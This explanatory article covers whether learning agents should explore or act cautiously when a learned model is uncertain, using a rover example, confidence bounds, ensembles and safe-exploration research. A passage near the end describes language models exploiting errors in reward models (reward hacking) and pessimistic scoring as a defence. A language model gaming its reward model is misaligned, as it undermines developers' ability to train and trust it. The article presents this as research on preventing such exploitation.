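# Caution or curiosity when a learned model has low confidence

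## What low confidence in a learned model is, and what makes an environment dangerous

A learned model is fitted to data to predict what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. The agent, which might be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a chemical plant, uses these predictions to choose its actions. Eventually it will meet a situation unlike anything in the data, where the predictions may be badly wrong. A good model gives some warning of this through lower confidence, meaning a wider range of plausible outcomes.

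Low confidence can be a reason to explore, since trying the uncertain action would supply data the model lacks. It can equally be a reason to hold back, ask for help or stop, since an action with unknown consequences might do harm. Control engineers have worked on this conflict since 1960, and the right choice depends largely on whether a mistake could be undone.

### Learning a model and planning with it

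Suppose a rover drives across rough ground every day to collect rock samples. It logs each step as a triple of the state it was in (position, tilt, battery charge), the action it took (a command to the wheels) and the state that followed. A learning algorithm then adjusts a function, nowadays usually a neural network, until it approximately predicts the next state from the current state and action. Once the predictions are reasonably accurate, the rover can use the function to simulate drives before trying them on the ground.

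*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known planner of this kind. At each step, the planner generates many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the model, and adds up the predicted reward, the score designers use to mark outcomes as good or bad. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. On a simulated running robot, the method matched two standard methods that use no model, with 8 and 125 times less experience. The savings carry over to hardware. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one-wheeled robot that beat a conventional controller at racing after eleven minutes of real-world driving.

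A learned model is less reliable where it has little training data. Where the rover has driven often, many nearby examples constrain the learned function. No examples constrain it on ground the rover has never touched, so its output there depends on the assumptions the designers built in. When Frauenknecht and colleagues compared a model's predictions with the true behaviour of a system, the error was small close to the training data and large away from it.

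Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, which favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a hundred routes are all worth 4, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the route with the largest overestimate, which will have a predicted reward of about 6.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once a planner optimises against it. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this effect model exploitation and express it as an inequality, in which the reward an agent actually collects is at least the predicted reward minus some gap C. The gap depends on how badly the model errs in the worst spot where the agent relies on it, and on how many steps ahead the agent plans.

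### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish two possible causes of a wide range of plausible outcomes. Someone flips the coin to learn p, its probability of landing heads. Their uncertainty about p is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data, and more flips reduce it. Even someone who knows p is uncertain how the next flip will land. That uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the process, and more flips don't reduce it.

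A coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads shows how differently the two kinds of uncertainty behave. If every value of p is equally likely at the start and the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips, the best estimate of p is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimate is 0.70 and its standard deviation is below 0.015, but the next flip is hardly any easier to predict.

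The two parts add up exactly if one measures them as variances. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the rule, known as the law of total variance:

total variance = average noise within each plausible model + variance between the models' average predictions

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. For the coin (heads counted as 1, tails as 0), the sum after 10 flips is 0.205 + 0.017 = 0.222. After 1,000 flips, the epistemic term has shrunk to 0.0002, and the aleatoric term is still about 0.21.

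Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a very noisy sensor with a state that the agent has never visited. Both make prediction hard, but the agent can learn only from the unvisited state. An agent that decides where to go by seeking any kind of unpredictability could stay in front of the noisy sensor indefinitely.

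The line between the two is less firm than the coin suggests. A die roll is random to a gambler but would be close to deterministic for a physicist with enough measurements, so what counts as noise depends partly on what the model keeps track of. Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, whose randomness is irreducible under standard theory. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that machine learning researchers use the two terms incoherently, attaching several different mathematical quantities to each. They prefer to start from the decision at hand and ask how much of the uncertainty new data would remove. This reducible uncertainty is what matters for exploration, but an agent with finite data can only estimate it, and by their account the usual estimate can be far off.

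### Measuring confidence

A single neural network that outputs a single number doesn't show how reliable that number is. The most common remedy is to train several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced groups of networks, or ensembles, as a way of estimating uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues applied the idea to planning. They train five networks, each on examples drawn at random with replacement from the full data set, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Each network outputs a predicted next state and a spread for the noise around it, which covers aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful, because all five have to fit much the same examples, but can diverge elsewhere.

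For M networks f₁ to f_M, a situation s and an action a, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has these formulas for the joint prediction μ and the disagreement u:

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The second is the ordinary variance of the predictions, and its square root is their standard deviation. Suppose the rover has two routes, A and B, and five networks each simulate both drives and add up the reward. For route A, the totals are 4.25, 4.75, 5, 5.25 and 5.75, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Route B crosses ground the rover has seldom driven on. Its totals are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

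A Gaussian process reaches the same kind of answer by another path. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, and a formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), states how strongly the function's values at two points x and x′ should resemble each other. Usually the resemblance fades with distance. After some observations y with noise variance σ², the prediction at a new point x has a mean and a variance that one can compute directly. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, state them as

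mean = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the kernel values between x and each observed point, K holds the kernel values among the observed points, and I is the identity matrix. The variance formula starts with the uncertainty at x before any data, k(x, x), and subtracts the amount by which the observations reduce it.

An example with one observation shows how this works. Let the starting variance be 1, the noise variance 0.01 and the observed value 2, and let the kernel be the common bell-shaped one, whose "length scale" sets how fast the resemblance between points fades with distance. At the observed point, the prediction is 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One length scale away, it is 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, it is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as with no data. If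 the assumptions behind the kernel hold, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean has about a 95% probability of containing the true value. For the rover, such a band runs from 4 to 6 for route A and from 0 to 8 for route B.

In a Gaussian process, the formula for the mean uses the observed values **y**, but the formula for the variance does not. With a fixed kernel, the model's confidence therefore depends only on where the agent has looked, and surprising results do not lower it. Chua and colleagues note that these models learn quickly from little data but struggle with complex or abrupt behaviour, such as a wheel striking a rock. Neural networks handle such behaviour better but tend to overfit when data are scarce.

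Neither method can supply knowledge of places where there are no data. Haußmann and colleagues fitted four methods, including a Gaussian process and an ensemble, to points from one stretch of a line. All four followed the true curve with similar uncertainty bands within that stretch, but the bands differed beyond it because each depended on its method's assumptions. Confidence estimates can also be badly wrong. Khan and Šiljak (2026) found in *Nothing to Disagree About* that when a simulated floor became slippery, prediction error more than doubled while ensemble disagreement fell by a quarter.

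### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Route A has the higher predicted reward. A rover exploits what it knows if it always takes the route with the highest predicted reward, and explores if it sometimes takes another route to learn more. It has to trade one off against the other, because it can't drive route A on a day it spends on route B.

Regret is the standard measure of performance. It is the total reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Srinivas and colleagues define it for an agent that picks a point x_t in each round t and receives a reward f(x_t). If x* is the best point, the loss in that round is f(x*) − f(x_t), and the regret R_T is the sum of these losses over T rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if the average loss R_T/T tends to zero as T grows. The agent can't calculate its own regret because it doesn't know f(x*).

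Suppose route A has a true value of 5 a day. If route B's true value is 6 and the rover never tries it, the rover loses 1 every day, or 100 over a hundred days, and its average loss never falls. If route B's true value is 2 and a single trial reveals this, the rover loses 3 once, an average of 0.03 a day over the same hundred days. By this measure, a lasting false belief is worse than one bad day.

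Control engineers call this conflict dual control, a concept the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960. A controller facing a system with unknown properties has to both steer it and experiment on it. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the control signal therefore needs to include probing, to identify the system, and caution, to keep it stable. Dual control takes future observations into account, whereas ordinary adaptive control adjusts only to past ones. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats this distinction as central to the subject. It makes the system's unknown properties part of the state, so that planning can account for what an action will reveal as well as what it will achieve.

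The optimal dual controller would settle the matter in principle, because it explores exactly as much as exploring is worth, but nobody can compute it except in small cases. The computation has to cover every observation that might follow each action, the beliefs that would result, the best action under those beliefs, and so on to the end of the task. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) states that finding the optimal dual controller is intractable in general. Working systems therefore use simpler rules for turning uncertainty into action, and researchers disagree about those rules.

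### Safe and dangerous environments

The calculation that made the loss from trying route B look small assumed that the rover could return to route A the next morning. Most of the theory of exploration assumes something similar, called ergodicity or reachability. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define it precisely as the assumption that from any state, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) leads with certainty to any other state. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists other forms of the assumption. One is periodically resetting the agent to a fresh start. A less obvious one is judging the agent only against the best it could still do after its earlier errors. By that standard, an agent that has ruined everything counts as a success, because all its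 remaining options are equally bad.

Physical machines seldom satisfy the assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash, and skiers who avoid descending into a valley with no lift. They also point out that it isn't enough for a way back to exist. If only one of two paths leads back and the agent cannot tell which, going out is unsafe.

An irreversible mistake is an action whose damage no later action can make good. An environment is dangerous if such a mistake is possible, and safe otherwise. A video game in which the player constantly loses points is still safe if the next game starts from zero. An environment can also be safe even if the agent can't return to every earlier state. A rover that rolls into a valley and can never climb out has lost nothing that matters if the valley holds equally good rocks. Whether an environment is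 dangerous depends on both the agent and its surroundings. For example, many helicopter crashes cause only a delay if a technician is there with spare rotor blades.

Four years after Moldovan and Abbeel, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to a much wider audience. It lists "safe exploration" as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. According to the paper, all autonomous learners sometimes need to take actions that look less than ideal in order to learn, and by definition the agent doesn't understand the consequences of these actions well. In an Atari game a bad choice only lowers the score, but elsewhere it can destroy the agent or "trap it in states it can't get out of." The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

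Two common exploration methods of the time did not distinguish between those experiments. One occasionally picks a random action, and the other values anything untried as though it were excellent. Engineers mostly dealt with this by hand-coding safeguards, such as programming a helicopter to climb whenever it came too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought that workable when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand, but they doubted this would be true for an agent running a power grid. They were fairly hopeful that an agent could do better with modest knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

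### Route A or route B

The rover predicts a reward of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on route A, and a reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 on route B. We assume the spread is epistemic in both cases, so driving a route would narrow it.

The two pairs of numbers don't show what a bad day on route B would involve. The rover might lose a few hours in loose gravel, or it might meet a steep slope. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulates Mars exploration with a rover that fails, and may be damaged, on any slope steeper than 30 degrees. Radio delays can make it impractical to check each move with an operator on Earth. A rover stranded on its first morning loses the 5 that route A would have brought each day, so its regret after a hundred days is 500, compared with 3 for a rover that only had a disappointing drive.

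Given only these predictions, the rover could take route A, try route B to learn from it, call for instructions and wait, or stay where it is. Which should it choose when the standard deviation is 2, and would the answer change if the rover knew it could always drive back?

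## The case for curiosity about what the model cannot predict

An optimistic rover would take route B. Optimism means valuing an uncertain action by the best outcome still plausible. The argument for it is that acting on an overestimate produces the data that correct it, while an underestimate keeps the agent from collecting such data. If the rover's estimate for route B is too high, it drives the route, brings back fewer rocks than predicted, and lowers the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the rover stays on route A and gathers no data about route B, so the estimate stays too low.

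Control theorists proved in the 1970s that an agent can settle permanently on the wrong policy if it always adopts the model that best fits its data and acts as though that model were true. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. By the time the agent settles, its model correctly predicts the results of the actions it keeps taking, but may still be wrong about all the others. A rover that stays on route A because it underestimates route B is in this position.

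### The upper confidence bound

The usual way to turn optimism into a rule is the upper confidence bound. For each action x, the agent takes the predicted reward μ(x) and adds a multiple k of the standard deviation σ(x):

score(x) = μ(x) + k σ(x)

It then takes the action with the highest score. With k = 2, the rover's scores are

route A: 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6

route B: 4 + 2 × 2 = 8

The rover therefore tries route B, and would with any multiplier above two thirds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on repeated choices of this kind, explains that an action can score high because its average reward is high or because the agent has seldom tried it, and either is a good reason to choose it.

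What the rover does next depends on what it finds. Suppose its uncertainty follows a bell curve, and one drive measures the route's value with a random error of standard deviation 1. If the measured value is 2, the estimate for route B falls to 2.4 and its standard deviation to 0.89. The new score is 4.2, so the rover goes back to route A the next morning. If the measured value is 6, the estimate rises to 5.6 and the score is 7.4, so the rover stays on route B. In both cases the uncertainty term shrinks by more than half, which is why this kind of exploration declines on its own.

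Srinivas and colleagues compare the upper confidence bound with two simpler rules. In their example, an agent searches for the hottest places in a building using 46 temperature sensors, and each reading uses battery power. An agent that considers only predicted reward is "too greedy too soon" and tends to get stuck at a spot that is merely warmer than its neighbours. An agent that considers only uncertainty maps the whole building efficiently but wastes readings on places that are obviously cold. The upper confidence bound directs readings to places that might still be the hottest.

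A short proof shows why the rule works. Suppose the true value of every action lies within k standard deviations of its prediction. The best action's score is then at least its true value. The agent chose the action with the highest score, so the chosen action's score is also at least the best action's true value. The chosen action's own true value can be at most 2kσ below its score. Therefore

loss in one round ≤ 2kσ(chosen action)

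An action can lead to a large loss only when the uncertainty about it is large, and taking the action reduces that uncertainty. For the rover's first drive on route B, the loss is at most 8.

Srinivas and colleagues add up these losses over T rounds and show that, with high probability, the regret is at most

√(C T β γ)

Here C is a constant that depends on the noise, √β is the multiplier used in the last round, and γ is the maximum information gain, the most that T observations could be expected to change the agent's beliefs. For the common bell-shaped kernel, β and γ grow so slowly that the average loss per round tends to zero. The multiplier must rise over time because the assumption about the true values must hold in every round. For two routes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a multiplier of 2.9 on the first day and 5.2 on the hundredth, both higher than the rover's 2.

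The guarantee is stronger when the list of actions is short. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) uses essentially one proof to show that regret grows only logarithmically with time for several versions of the rule. At that rate, a rover's regret after 10,000 days would be about twice its regret after 100. The proof's only probabilistic step is the assumption that the estimates stay within their confidence bands, and the rest is arithmetic.

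These results also require that the agent can collect more data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper confidence bound to introduce learning by interaction, but a lower one to introduce learning from a fixed data set. Without new data, the agent cannot test its overestimates during learning, so optimism loses its main advantage.

### Optimism in planning

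A rover that plans with a learned model chooses among long sequences of actions, and its model predicts states of the world rather than the value of a whole route. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a general form of optimism that covers this case. The agent considers all the environments consistent with its data, picks the most favourable one, and takes the best actions for that environment.

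In practice this means searching over policies and models at the same time, which is very hard. According to *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), the most efficient method gives the planner extra imaginary controls, one for each state variable, that let it choose how the model errs in its favour. The paper's simulated humanoid has 21 real controls and 67 state variables, so the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step instead of 21.

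SOMBRL, which stands for "scalable and optimistic model-based RL", avoids this search. It plans with the average model and adds an exploration bonus, a reward proportional to the model's uncertainty. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

reward + λ × uncertainty

over all the steps of an imagined run. The uncertainty can come from an ensemble. Because the bonus accumulates along the way, the planner can find it worthwhile to cross familiar ground in order to reach unfamiliar ground.

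The weight λ sets how much the agent explores. When λ is zero, the bonus disappears and the agent is greedy, taking whatever the average model rates highest. As λ tends to infinity, the task reward stops mattering and the agent seeks only information. For values in between, a rover would detour over unfamiliar ground if it didn't miss too many rocks by doing so.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that planning with an average model counts as optimism if λ is large enough. The error from using the average model is then at most λ times the uncertainty accumulated along the path, so no policy's score is below its true return. The rest of the argument is much like the one for single actions, and regret again grows more slowly than the number of attempts for many common kernels. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. It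 also gives a formula for λ, but the experiments with neural networks tuned λ automatically instead.

Sukhija and colleagues compared optimistic and greedy versions of several existing methods. Optimism helped most clearly in tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent receives nothing until it has nearly succeeded. In MountainCar, for example, the car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The optimistic agent solved this task and the greedy ones failed. On tasks where the agent sees only images, the two versions mostly performed alike, but the optimistic one did better at spinning an object with a robot finger and at the Atari game Venture, where the greedy one never scored.

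The gap widened when the researchers made a small change to the reward, penalizing the agent for large movements. The greedy version then failed at two tasks, including the finger task, which it had managed without the penalty. The penalty is immediate and certain, so an agent that has never seen the benefit of large movements has no reason to make them.

The same thing happened on hardware, when a radio-controlled car had to learn to drift into a parking position with a sparse reward. The optimistic version learned the manoeuvre in 20 real-world trials. The greedy version succeeded in one of five training attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position. Five attempts is a small sample, but the theory of the 1970s would predict this failure. Simulations with a more informative reward showed little difference between the two versions, so optimism seems to matter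 most when ordinary behaviour reveals little about where the reward is.

### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

SOMBRL depends on its uncertainty estimate, and ensembles can be confident and wrong. Mete and colleagues avoid the estimate by building optimism into the training of the model. They adapt a method that Kumar and Becker published in 1982, which selects the model that maximises

α × (best reward achievable under the model) + (average fit to the data)

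If two models fit the data about equally well, the method picks the one that predicts more reward. A rover with little data on route B would use a model in which the route is worth 6 rather than one in which it is worth 4, and would take that route. If the drive went badly, that model would fit the data less well and the method would drop it.

The weight α has to shrink towards zero so that fit to the data eventually outweighs the push towards reward. It also has to shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, or the push towards reward would fade too soon. Kumar and Becker proved that, under those conditions, the policy converges to an optimal one in a time-averaged sense. The method is closely related to the upper confidence bound. An agent using a confidence bound chooses the best model within a fixed limit on how badly it may fit, while this method penalizes bad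 fit instead of setting a limit.

Mete and colleagues added a term of this kind to DreamerV3, a leading system that learns a model from images and then trains its policy on sequences imagined with that model. The term makes imagined transitions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected, and adding it made training take about 20% longer.

The headline result is that optimism raised the average score on a benchmark of 26 Atari games from 97% to 153% of human level, with about two hours of play per game and random play counted as zero. That average overstates the method's benefit, because converting the individual scores to the same scale shows that two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the gain. On Krull the median run was worse with optimism than without it, so a few exceptional runs must have lifted the mean. Optimism raised the mean score in 14 games, lowered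 it in 11 and left it at zero in Freeway.

Games that are hard to explore provide better evidence. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the optimistic version scored nearly twice as much after 40 million steps. Adding the same term to another system, STORM, produced the first points on Freeway, although the average over all games rose only from 76% to 81%.

The amount of optimism matters a great deal. Mete and colleagues used a constant α of 0.0001, and a value of 0.1 ruined performance on a task of swinging up and balancing a pole. An earlier paper, *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that an optimistic agent with neural networks can fixate on its least accurate models, which looks very much like model exploitation. Optimism is supposed to make this useful, since visiting an overestimated state should correct the estimate, but it helps only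 if the network actually corrects its estimate after the visit.

### Pessimism where nothing can break

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) found that whether optimism or caution works better under uncertainty depends on the task. Optimism does not always win even in a simulator, where a robot that falls over can start again, so caution is useful for more than preventing damage.

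Moskovitz and colleagues worked with actor-critic methods, which do not predict future states. One network, the critic, predicts the total future reward of an action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. The researchers trained two critics and used the difference between the critics' predictions to measure uncertainty. The pessimistic setting took the average of the two predictions and subtracted an amount based on their difference. The optimistic setting used the average alone, which they called optimistic because such averages tend to be too high.

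The optimistic agent did better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, and the pessimistic agent did better on Hopper, which has one leg. Moskovitz and colleagues then built an agent that chose optimism or pessimism before each attempt, based on which had recently improved its score. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it grew steadily more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then became more optimistic. It finished with 6,336 points on average, compared with 5,642 for a similar agent that didn't switch.

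Pessimism helps here because critics learn from their own estimates. A critic's training target for an action is the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate of what will follow. The actor tends to choose actions the critic has overestimated, just as a planner does with a model. Those overestimates then enter the targets for earlier actions, and the error spreads backwards through the task. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates counteracts this. If the critics give an action 10 and 14, the agent uses 10 rather than the average of 12. This corrects a statistical bias, and it would be just as useful if falls did no harm.

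In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan (2025) combine both attitudes by training two actors. An optimistic actor chooses actions to try in the environment, while a pessimistic one supplies the critic's training targets and performs the task during evaluation. The researchers compared this design with five other methods, including the one by Moskovitz and colleagues, on 30 simulated walking and object-handling tasks. It reached the best competing method's final score with 60% as many steps.

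Nauman and Cygan also ran a version in which the optimistic actor both collected the data and judged them. On 15 of the tasks, it achieved only 8% of the full method's score with light training and 17% with heavy training. The optimism that helped in collecting data severely hurt performance when it was also used to judge them. The two actors also had to stay fairly similar. Without a penalty for differences between them, the scores were 42% and 77% of the full method's, probably because the critic then had too little data on what the pessimistic actor would do.

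Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, divide the work in the same way but remove the pessimism. Their exploring actor adds a bonus for uncertainty, and a second actor follows the estimate without the bonus. They use only the second actor to learn task values, because the exploring actor would distort them.

The researchers also found three reasons why value uncertainty had been an unreliable guide to exploration in neural networks. Some networks became confident in the gaps between clusters of data, where they had seen nothing. The random component that kept the networks' predictions different also added noise to the reward signal. The networks also gradually lost the ability to learn, which is a serious problem when the learning target changes whenever the agent explores somewhere new. In a maze with no reward, the agent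 eventually stopped reaching new places unless the researchers partly reset some of its networks at intervals. With remedies for all three problems, the method outperformed strong competing methods at reaching new states and completing tasks.

### Making up early losses

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent got a fresh start after each attempt. The regret theorems make a similar assumption. In the main theorem for SOMBRL, every attempt begins from the same state and the reward at each step is bounded, so a terrible first attempt does not reduce the reward available in the second.

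Whether the rover should try an uncertain route depends on how many days it has left. Suppose route A is worth exactly 5 points a day, route B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and a single drive reveals which. Trying route B loses 1 point on average on the first day. After that it gains half a point a day on average, because half the time the rover has found a route that is better by 1 point. Overall, the trial loses half a point on average with two days left, but gains 48.5 points with a hundred.

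The rover might also get stuck on route B on the first morning and lose all 500 points that route A would have earned. If the chance of that is above about 9%, trying route B is no longer worthwhile. A stuck rover would have learned that the route was dangerous, but it could never use the information. Theorists have proved more generally that optimism can fail when losses can't be recovered.

The upper confidence bound can even raise a route's score when one network lowers its prediction, because the standard deviation grows whether predictions spread upward or downward. The five networks' totals for route B were 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which gave it a score of 8. Suppose the first network detects a steep slope and changes its prediction from 1 to −11. The mean falls to 1.6, but the standard deviation rises to 6.4, and route B's score rises to 14.5.

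## The case for caution about what the model cannot predict

A pessimistic rover would respond to the steep slope by lowering route B's score. Pessimism means valuing an uncertain action by the worst outcome still plausible. The usual rule for it is the lower confidence bound, which differs from the upper one by a single sign:

score(x) = μ(x) − k σ(x)

With k = 2, the rover's scores are

route A: 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4

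route B: 4 − 2 × 2 = 0

The rover takes route A, and would take route B only if B's predicted reward rose above 8. Learning about the slope raised route B's optimistic score to 14.5, but it lowers B's pessimistic score to −11.3.

### Why a planner needs correcting

The argument for pessimism starts from model exploitation, a planner's tendency to pick actions its model overrates. The largest overestimates occur where the model has the least data.

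Suppose the rover can choose among 50 familiar routes and 50 unfamiliar ones, each with a true reward of 4. The model's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar routes and 2 on unfamiliar ones. The highest predicted reward will be about 5.1 among the familiar routes and about 8.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar route and get less than half the predicted reward, even though the model has no overall bias. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the 8.5 to 4.5, close to the true reward.

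The proof for the upper confidence bound has a mirror image. If every true value lies within k standard deviations of its prediction, the chosen action is worth at least its score, and its score is at least as high as the best action's. The best action's score can be at most 2kσ below its true value. Therefore

loss in one round ≤ 2kσ(best action)

The bound on an optimist's loss depends on its uncertainty about the action it chooses, which shrinks when it takes that action. A pessimist's loss depends on its uncertainty about the best action, which it might never take. But the pessimist has a guaranteed minimum return if its confidence bands are right. In that case, a rover on route A earns at least 4 a day, while one on route B might earn nothing.

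### Learning from a fixed data set

Pessimism is most common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from existing records, such as driving logs or medical files, and can't collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism is counterproductive here because the agent ends up with a policy that relies on its untested overestimates.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced an influential way of learning cautiously from a fixed data set. Their agent fits an ensemble of models to the data, then learns a policy inside the models, where each imagined step earns

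reward − λ × uncertainty

The subtracted amount is an uncertainty penalty. It accumulates along the imagined path, so a short stretch through unfamiliar states incurs a smaller total penalty than a long one. SOMBRL, the optimistic method from five years later, uses the same formula but adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it.

The penalty has a theoretical justification. When the model predicts the wrong next state, it misjudges future reward by the difference in value between that state and the one that would really follow. Added up along an imagined path, with later steps discounted, these differences are exactly the gap between predicted and true return. If the uncertainty measure is never smaller than the model's error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, then

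true return ≥ predicted return − λ × accumulated uncertainty

The agent maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the reward it will really get. Yu and colleagues prove that its policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the uncertainty that the other policy accumulates. In particular, the agent's policy should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is likely to be accurate along the paths that policy took.

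In practice nobody can check that the uncertainty measure is at least as large as the model's true error. MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, with the penalty's weight, λ, tuned by hand. It still beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 data sets from simulated walking and running. On the twelfth it scored 24, against 56 without the penalty and 112 for simple imitation of the data.

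An agent trained with a penalty can still learn behavior that its data don't contain. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and used them to train a policy that also jumped as high as possible. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 by the new measure, while MOPO scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. On a similar task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, removing the penalty cut the score from 2,531 to 14.

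Engineers now use such penalties on real robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from about an hour of recorded movement and no physics simulator. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination by exploiting the model's errors, then collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, it often stood still, while a value of 1 worked. The recordings contained no falls, and the penalty helped by keeping the robot near movements the model had been trained on. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the set-up and also found that a larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance but lowered the imagined reward.

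The same idea appears in the training of language models. Developers often fit a reward model to people's judgments of which answers are better, then train the language model to score well on it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes pessimism, or giving an answer less reward when the reward model is unsure about it, as a natural safeguard. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments with ensembles of reward models show that cautious scoring can substantially reduce how much the language model exploits their errors. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes, partly because all the reward models in it came from the same language model.

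### Discovering which action is cautious

A penalty steers the agent towards familiar situations, but the cautious action in a new situation isn't always obvious. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn the cautious action without any information about which actions are safe.

In the researchers' simplest task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten are guesses at the digit, with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which they think of as asking for help, always gives a reward of 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. A person who has no idea which digit matches a boot would take the certain 0.25. An agent that relied on a single neural network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images, because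 overestimating the reward for just one of the ten digits is enough to make guessing look better than asking for help.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict reward, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions are similar for digits but can differ widely for boots. Their predictions for the eleventh action all match, because that action gave a reward of 0.25 for every training image.

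The agent turns this disagreement into a policy with the k-of-N rule. In each of 100 rounds, it

- draws N of the networks at random,
- works out how much reward its current policy would earn under each of them,
- keeps the k networks under which the policy does worst, and
- adjusts the policy to do better under those k.

An agent with k equal to N plans for the average case, while a 1-of-20 agent plans for something close to the worst case. If any of its 20 networks predicts that calling a boot a "3" earns nothing, the agent will prefer the 0.25 to that guess.

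When the researchers trained a policy for one new image at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters. The letters it labelled as digits tended to be ones like o, s and z, which look like 0, 5 and 2. It asked for help on only 2% of ordinary digits, so its caution was fairly selective. When one policy had to cover all the new images at once, the agent prepared for networks that were bad on average across thousands of images, and it asked for help much less often, on 29% of clothing images and about 6% of letters.

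The next task has no help action. Naming the digit 0 earns a reward of 1 if correct and loses 0.22 if wrong. Both amounts rise steadily with the digit, reaching 10 and 1.22 for the digit 9. For a random guess, every digit has the same average reward, −0.1, but larger digits risk a larger loss. An agent that maximizes only average reward therefore has no reason to prefer a small digit on an unreadable image. The more pessimistic agents chose smaller digits on clothing images, without any instruction that small digits were safer.

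In a third task, agents could get help only when the image contained a particular signal, and asking at any other time brought the worst possible penalty. The cautious agents asked for help when it was available and otherwise fell back on small digits.

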